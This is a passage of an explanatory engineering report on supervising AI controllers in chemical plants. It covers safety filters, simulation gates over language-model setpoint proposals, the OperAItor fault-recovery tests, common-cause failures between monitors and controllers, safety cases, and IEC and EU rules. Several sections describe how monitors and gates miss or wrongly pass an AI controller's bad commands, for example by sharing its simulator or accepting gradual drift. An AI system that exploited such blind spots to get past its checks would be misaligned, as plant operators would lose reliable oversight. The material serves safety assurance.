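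Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. If fouled cooling makes the temperature rise by 1 °C per minute even with the feed closed, the filter cannot meet its limit of 0.5 °C per minute at 107 °C. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts in advance, but only for linear systems. For any other plant, the designers at least have to specify what happens when the calculation has no solution, such as starting the fallback controller.

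A filter can also make the plant run badly while keeping it within its limits. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points, endless oscillations and trajectories that grow without bound, all of which a filter can introduce into a system that was stable without it. In a milder case, an overly aggressive AI controller would hold the reactor just below 108 °C, where small disturbances are enough to trip it. The barrier should therefore be well below the trip limit.

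Researchers disagree about how these filters affect wear. Hobbs and colleagues expect them to make smooth corrections rather than the abrupt changes of a switch. Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off and wear out the valves. Both can be right, because the formula for the reactor is smooth, but measurement noise of 0.5 °C moves the permitted feed opening by about 3 percentage points, and the valve follows the noise.

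The example also assumes that the temperature responds to the feed immediately. New reactant actually accumulates before it reacts, so h would have to include the unreacted material, which the thermometer does not measure.

### A simulation-based gate over a language model

A language model that changes setpoints every few minutes leaves enough time to simulate each proposal. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Christian Rosenthal, July 2026) tests such a command gate on a simulated 40-stage column that separates two liquids. Every five minutes, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes target compositions for the top and bottom products. Model predictive control, which plans its moves with a simplified model of the column, then steers the column toward these targets.

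The gate copies the current state of the simulated column and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. It checks the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve ranges. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last targets it accepted, and records which limit the copy broke and by how much. If there are no earlier accepted targets, the run ends.

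Rosenthal first compared the language model without the gate against model predictive control with fixed targets, at 16 operating points away from the normal one. The figures are the accumulated deviation from the specified compositions, at the 95th percentile of the runs:

| Task | Predictive control alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the column to its specification | 162 | 59 |
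| Hold the specification after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model helped considerably where the simplified model of the column fitted badly and the targets needed rethinking. For holding a known specification, it made the result about ten times worse. A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, made it worse by a factor of only about two, so the size of the effect depends on the model. When simple control loops were used instead of predictive control, they performed worse with the language model than without it in every disturbance test. Rosenthal recommends predictive control as the default and a gated language model only for replanning.

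#### What the gate caught

At one operating point, the language model responded to a 20% increase in feed by moving its targets to follow the falling purity in six of ten runs. The gate cut the 95th-percentile deviation in this test from 11.5 to 0.77, but it did not bring the column back to specification. The gate had accepted the first small steps away from the specification because each looked harmless over 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had also drifted. Adding one sentence to the prompt removed the behaviour in all ten runs.

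Across 200 gated runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. It blocked 534 of these because the upper safety limit on the top product's purity was 99%, the same as the specified purity. Ordinary control settled at most a few hundredths of a percentage point above the specification, so the simulation exceeded the limit almost at once. At one operating point, this ended all 50 runs at the first decision, although the language model had performed well there without the gate.

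It would be wrong to count all 534 as false alarms. Rosenthal also sorts the 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no earlier target | 51 |

The 318 replacements often improved control, because the language model's own proposals were making it worse. At the normal operating point, the gate blocked every proposal after the first in three of the five tests, which effectively removed the language model from control. The obvious fix is to set the specification slightly inside the limit rather than at it. For the reactor, the equivalent mistake would be a setpoint of 108 °C with a gate that blocks anything predicted to exceed 108 °C.

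Rosenthal's gate also differs from the Simplex design in a more basic way, which is evident in the 221 blocks that changed nothing. A Simplex switch hands over to a controller that can keep the process safe from its current state, whereas Rosenthal's gate falls back on an old target that passed its check in an earlier state and may fail the same check now. Hobbs and colleagues also describe designs that reuse an old plan, but the plan has to end in a state known to be safe. Without that condition, a gate can filter out many bad proposals but cannot guarantee that the column stays within its limits.

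### Four language models and 20 plant faults

Vyas and Mercangöz tested more ways of checking commands in *OperAItor*, published in November 2026. The language model is meant to help a simulated chemical plant recover from faults before one of the 11 interlocks shuts it down, rather than to improve the plant's performance. The 20 scenarios include failed pumps, a leaking drum, a biased sensor and combinations of up to three faults. Without a language model, 18 of them end with the plant shutting down.

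A basic check always rejects commands that are not on the model's fixed list or that the plant cannot execute. The researchers then compared five arrangements:

- No further check.
- A judge, which is a second call to the same language model.
- A simulation of the next 30 minutes, which also compares the proposal with doing nothing.
- Deterministic checks on a written record for each action. The record has to cite trusted measurements, name the hazard and follow the operating procedure, and the action has to lie within the model's authority.
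- The same deterministic checks followed by a 30-minute simulation.

The model could revise a rejected proposal up to three times. Each combination ran once per scenario, with these numbers of plant stops out of 20:

| Language model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Deterministic | Deterministic and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
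| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With checks, the three stronger models reduced the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. But each also had seven stops without any check, so most of the improvement came from having something that could start a standby pump. Each case was run only once, so a difference of one or two stops is weak evidence for any particular check.

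Checks mattered more when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. In that version of the experiment, the plant stopped nine times without a check, 11 times with the judge, and five times with either the simulation or the deterministic checks. More interventions give a model more chances to do harm. (The two versions also differed in how they diagnosed faults, so the comparison between them is loose.)

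The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, benefited most from the deterministic checks, perhaps because they prompted it to act rather than because they blocked bad commands. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without the checks, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and receiving specific feedback may have guided it to a useful command. The judge, a second call to the same weak model, raised the model's stops to 15. It is likely to share the model's errors, and it can also reject a command that would have saved the plant.

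A valid command can make a plant shut down sooner. When the reflux drum, which collects condensed product, began to leak, GPT-5 nano operating without a check lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew off more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without any intervention. With the simulation check, the system instead reduced throughput and the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

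#### Limits of the experiment

The simulation check had the advantage of using an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true current state and faults. A simulator of a real plant would have wrong parameters and would have to infer the plant's state from imperfect sensors. Rosenthal's gate has the same limitation.

The tests also paused the plant's clock while the language model and the checks ran. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took 405 seconds per decision on average. In the fastest scenario, the plant shuts down 414 seconds after a reflux pump fails. Even if the fault had been obvious immediately, the standby pump would have had only nine seconds to prevent the shutdown. GPT-5 nano with the deterministic checks took 28 seconds, which is far more practical.

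In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions or extra equipment might work, but with the options tested, it was right to call for help or shut down in a controlled way. A layer meant to avoid trips must be able to do the same, because repeated attempts to recover could leave the plant in a worse state when it finally trips.

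The number of plant stops is also an imperfect measure of demands on the safety system, because it omits trips that leave the plant running and includes failures of the simulation itself. To estimate a demand rate, an owner would need to record every interlock activation.

### When the layer earns risk credit

If a monitor and fallback prevent half of the reactor's trips, the owner saves production even if no one can prove how reliable they are. Taking risk credit for them requires stronger evidence, because it means entering a lower demand rate in the layer of protection analysis and possibly accepting a weaker trip as a result.

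The risk reduction factor of an ordinary control function is capped at 10. This cap also applies to checks and fallback controllers, and they provide no risk reduction for failures they share with the AI controller. If the monitor and the AI controller run on the same server, a crash can freeze the feed valve and stop the monitor at the same time. If they share a thermometer, a fault in it can give both a wrong reading. A jammed control valve also disables the fallback controller, which has to use the same valve, whereas the trip has its own.

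A shared plant model is a less obvious source of common-cause failure. If a gate checks the AI controller's requests on the same simulator that trained the controller, it will accept the mistakes caused by the simulator's errors. *GURU* makes a related point about nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy, and the usual defence is to use different designs. A plain rule, such as handing over to the fallback controller when a separate sensor reads 105 °C, could be a better check than a sophisticated simulation that repeats the controller's mistake.

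A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI controller alone would cause five demands a year, and the monitor fails to prevent 10% of them for reasons of its own. If it also misses a fraction c of them because of something it shares with the AI controller, the remaining demand rate is:

D = 5 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.1]

| Shared fraction c | Demands per year | Actual reduction factor |
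|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 1.85 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1 |

If c, the share of errors caused by a shared weakness, is 10%, the benefit falls by nearly half. The reactor tolerates about one demand on the shutdown system every four years, so the AI controller alone can be allowed to cause at most 1.3 demands a year. Nobody can measure c before operation, so the owner can only remove shared parts or claim less credit.

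The monitor must also be independent of the trip if the analysis multiplies their failure probabilities. A monitor that reads the trip's thermometer may prevent many demands, but it will miss a slow drift in that thermometer that disables the trip. The analysis should not apply the factor of 10 to demands that the AI controller did not cause. If a cooling pump fails, for example, handing control to the old loop helps only if that loop copes better than the AI controller.

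By these standards, neither Rosenthal's gate nor the simulation check in *OperAItor* yet qualifies for credit on a real plant, because both relied on a perfect copy of the process. The deterministic checks in *OperAItor* do not need such a copy, but they verify evidence, authority and procedure rather than the physical result, so an action can pass all of them and still cause a trip.

An owner who does claim credit has to test the layer like any other protection, for example by forcing a handover every month and checking that the old loop takes control of every valve. The trip limit should stay where it is, because it has to protect the reactor even if this layer fails.

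## How such a plant is assessed and approved

Before an AI controller takes over the hypothetical reactor, the owner has to convince people who did not design the plant that it will still be safe enough. A common way to do this is with a safety case, a written argument that breaks one claim about the whole plant into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. A note in the voting draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), suggests using a safety case to show that a system conforms.

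### A safety case for the reactor

Take the larger reactor, with mechanical limits on its valves, a trip at 110 °C and a second trip that closes the feed valve below 80 °C. The main claim is that the tank bursts no more than once in 100,000 years. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Main evidence | Reopen for an AI controller? | Knowledge of the model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has identified the hazards | Hazard study covering every valve position the controller can command | Yes, because the old loop moved only the cooling-water valve | No |
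| The trips detect each hazard in time | Fastest rise of 4 °C per minute and a 2-minute response, giving a peak of 118 °C | Yes, and again if the controller gains another valve | No |
| The trip overrides the controller | Wiring and piping drawings, trip tests, proof-test records | Partly: the valve is as reliable as before, but the controller may operate other equipment after a trip | No |
| The trip is independent of the controller | List of shared sensors, power supplies, networks, tools and simulators | Yes | Only of its data sources, simulator and connections |
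| Demands stay below one in four years | Simulated faults, operating record, trip log | Yes, and again after each retraining | Of its behaviour, unless the trip is good enough at any demand rate |

For the first four claims, the assessor can treat the AI controller as a device that may send any command at any time. Some of the evidence is easy to get. For example, technicians can test the override by filling the tank with water, setting the controller's output to 100% feed and tripping the reactor. If the flow stops within the specified time and stays at zero, the result also holds for any later model that sends its commands through the same wires.

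The detection claim has to be almost perfectly true. Suppose the reactor faces one demand every ten years, but the trips cannot catch a fraction x of these demands, for instance because reactant has built up in a way that no sensor shows. With the earlier PFD of 0.00438 and a bursting disc that fails in 1% of runaways, the tank bursts this many times per year:

0.1 × [x + (1 − x) × 0.00438] × 0.01

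The result stays below the tolerable 0.00001 only if x is below 0.56%, or about one demand in 180. If x were 2%, the tank would burst 2.4 times as often as the owner tolerates. Even if the trip never broke, x would have to stay below 1%. An AI controller can increase x without causing more demands, by taking the plant into combinations of settings that the old loop never reached. Time is therefore likely to be better spent on the hazard study than on refining the PFD.

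Only the demand-rate claim depends on how the controller behaves. Since the owner cannot prove this claim in advance, an assessor might approve the controller on conditions. The approval could cover one version of the model and a fixed list of valves, and require a return to the old loop after two demands in a year. Alternatively, the owner could use the trip that fails one-tenth as often, and the safety case for this hazard would no longer need the demand-rate claim.

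Winther and Fredriksen draw the safety argument for an AI upgrade in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram for safety cases. They ask for new evidence only for the independence claim. That would be enough if the AI controlled the same valves as the old control logic and caused no more demands on the shutdown system. The reactor's controller now also controls the feed valve, so the owner has to reopen the claims about hazards and detection as well.

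### When a control system counts as safety-related

The AI controller can stay outside the safety standards only if it is not itself a safety-related system. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* reproduces an IEC summary, dated 2005, of what IEC 61508 requires for this. The owner must:

1. allow for more than 10^−5 dangerous failures of the control system per hour
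2. demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate allowed for
3. determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes
4. keep it separate from and independent of all safety-related systems.

The 2010 edition, which is still current, has essentially the same conditions. None of them concerns how the controller works, so they apply to a neural network as they did to the old temperature loop.

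The first condition is the cap on claimed reliability, and the rate of 0.1 failures a year in the reactor's risk analysis, or 1.1 × 10^−5 per hour, just satisfies it. The second is much harder to meet. As evidence, the standard accepts operating experience from a similar application, a recognised type of reliability analysis or a database of generic equipment. None of these suits a policy that developers trained for one reactor and retrain every month. An owner without such evidence can still satisfy the condition by assuming a much higher failure rate, perhaps five dangerous failures a year, and buying a trip designed for that rate.

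The third condition can be met even though nobody can list all the ways the model might fail, because the failure modes that matter are wrong valve positions and the reactor has a limited number of valves. The engineers can assume that any valve may move to any position at any time, in any order. This assumption is more pessimistic than a list of known software faults and more likely to be complete.

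A control system that fails one of the conditions has to meet the standard itself, which an AI controller would be unable to do. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all. Under the standard, safety software should have a correct specification, no built-in design faults, a simple structure and predictable behaviour. A trained model has difficulty meeting all four requirements. Lundteigen also notes that control functions fall within functional safety when safety depends on their working continuously, as in railway signalling. The thrusters that hold a drilling rig over its well raise the same issue.

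### Technology classes and usage levels

The main international guidance on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help design safety functions. The reactor is an example of the second.

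TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can apply the existing functional safety standards in full.
- Class II: the existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the required properties.
- Class III: no known set of methods achieves them.

A small model with a transparent formula might be in class I, while a large neural network is in class II at best. The usage levels describe what the AI does, and the examples here apply them to the reactor:

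| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to close the feed shutdown valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making its decisions | A model that looks for signs of a sticking valve |
| B1 and B2 | Used only in developing the safety system; in B1 the resulting function can make automatic decisions, in B2 it cannot | A tool that helps to write or check the trip logic |
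| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The AI controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that forecasts product prices on a separate network |

The AI controller belongs in level C even if it shares nothing with the trip, because it still affects the demand rate, which is how often the trip has to act. Separate wiring is therefore not enough to justify level D.

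TR 5469 is non-binding guidance. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that courts and other organisations still tend to read such documents as the profession's view of how things should be done, so errors in them matter. Ladkin objects to how TR 5469 describes an AI system, as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm has no safety role of its own, so developers can often check it like ordinary software.

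Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive control, in which a neural network changes the commands to the machine and may go on learning during operation. NASA tested such a system on a modified F-15, aiming to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The network is part of the controller, so it sends commands instead of predictions, embodies the application's goals, and can cause harm if its commands are wrong. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control and will not adequately address its safety.

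The objection is partly about wording, since Ladkin acknowledges that TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. The point about the algorithm is stronger, because nobody could check a learned policy as if it were a software library. The criticism matters little for a plant with an automatic trip, because the plant's safety argument does not depend on how the AI works internally. It matters more for an aircraft or a drilling rig, which has no simple safe state. Ladkin says that any safety function has to come between the adaptive controller and the actuators, which is also where a safety solenoid overrides the reactor's controller.

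### Where the new standards stand

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 keeps the three uses from TR 5469 and sets requirements for architectures. That makes it the natural place to answer Ladkin's criticism. TS 22440 is still a draft. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

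The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record (2026), and IEC registered the software part for final approval in June. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

In the 2025 voting draft, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with TS 22440. The draft leaves class III software out of its scope, although it allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. If the final text keeps this scope, developers will for the first time have a recognised route for some AI inside safety functions, but they cannot complete it until TS 22440 is ready. The reactor's trip contains no AI, so other changes matter more for the reactor. The new edition adds rules on how independent the people who verify, validate and assess a system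 must be, and more detailed requirements for their competence.

IEC has not yet replaced the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, so process plants still have to follow its rules on separating control from safety.

### What the law requires

Norwegian offshore law regulates safety barriers in the same way whatever type of controller a company uses. It has rules on safety functions and process safety systems, and its Management Regulations require sufficient independence between barriers wherever a facility needs more than one. A company that installs an AI controller therefore has to show that its barriers are still independent and sufficient, but it needs no separate licence for the model. For the technical details, Lundteigen refers to a guideline on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 from the industry association Offshore Norway, now in its seventh edition (2026).

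In the European Union, a chemical site that holds large quantities of dangerous substances needs a safety report under the Seveso III Directive. The operator must review the report when a change could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. Giving a learned policy control of the feed valve could be such a change.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. In a chemical plant, these rules are more relevant to a stirrer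 or a robot than to the reaction itself, but they also suit the reactor, where the 110 °C limit stays fixed while the controller learns.

#### Is the AI controller a "safety component"?

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include certain safety components. Under the original text, an AI system was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The second condition could have covered almost every AI controller in a hazardous plant.

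The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows the term "safety component". Under its recitals, which explain the law's aims, a system fulfils a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation. On this test, the reactor's AI controller is not a safety component, because its purpose is to make more product.

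The consequences of failure still seem to matter. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI that only optimises performance escapes automatic high-risk duties if its failure poses no health or safety risk. With an effective trip, a bad command normally leads to a shutdown and lost production, so the controller probably falls outside the definition. Without the trip, the same controller could cause an explosion, and the exemption would be hard to defend. The legal answer therefore depends on much the same evidence as the safety case. The position is less clear for a controller that could wreck a pump without setting off a trip, because the definition also covers property.

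The supplier's claims about the product also count. If the supplier advertises the controller as preventing runaways, or the owner asks for risk credit for this, preventing danger becomes part of the controller's intended purpose. A language model that handles faults before an interlock has to act, like the one in *OperAItor*, is closer to having that purpose than an optimiser that saves steam.

Under the EU AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only in two settings. The first, listed in Annex III, is the operation of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This includes a town's heating network but not a chemical reactor. The second is a product that needs outside certification under EU product law, which can include pressure equipment such as the reactor's tank.

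The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for both groups. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for products. A new Article 6(1a), which further narrows the term "safety component", applies from that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

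The AI Act's full high-risk regime no longer applies directly to machinery, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should also apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether to assure the AI model as well

Winther and Fredriksen propose assuring the whole system and treating the AI as a black box. They advise looking first for a design in which little depends on the AI. Testing alone cannot establish the reliability that a safety-critical AI would need, so without this approach developers would have to look inside the model or restrict its training.

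Others also build a safety argument about the model. Winther and Fredriksen describe one method for this, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021 as a six-stage process for collecting safety evidence while developers build a learned component and integrate it into a system. They later applied it to a satellite system that detects wildfires. TR 5469 also includes a method for analysing what can go wrong in training. Ladkin sets a stricter standard, that an adaptive controller should be accurate on all inputs in its operating range.

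These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different systems. The wildfire detector is itself the alarm, and an aircraft cannot shut down in mid-air. Winther and Fredriksen agree that the evidence must address the AI when it is a key part of the protection. The dispute is about plants like the reactor, where a trip exists but the owner also relies on the controller to keep demands on it rare. There the owner needs only enough evidence about the model to support a rate of one demand in four years. Simulated faults, a test without the limiter and a record of the temperature margin are reasonable evidence for that rate. A full assurance process for the model would cost more, and the owner would still have to do the hazard study.

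The two sides also differ on models that keep learning. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines earlier testing, because the function gradually drifts from the behaviour the developers tested. Winther and Fredriksen accept continuous learning if the model operates behind a safety function. Both are right about their own case, since the warning concerns functions whose safety depends on that testing.

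The history of programmable controllers gives some support to those who want better methods for assuring models. Lundteigen recalls that engineers in the 1980s doubted whether these controllers belonged in safety systems, because software seemed opaque, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. Methods improved, IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and suppliers now sell programmable controllers certified for safety systems. AI may gain acceptance in the same way, but a trained model is harder to assure because it has no written specification to check it against.

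An owner who needs no assurance of the model can still use AI to test the safety case. Developers could train a second policy on the simulator and reward it for pushing the reactor past 130 °C despite the trips. Each success would reveal either a hazard the study missed or an error in the simulator. A lack of successes would be much weaker evidence, because the real reactor may behave in ways that the simulated one cannot.
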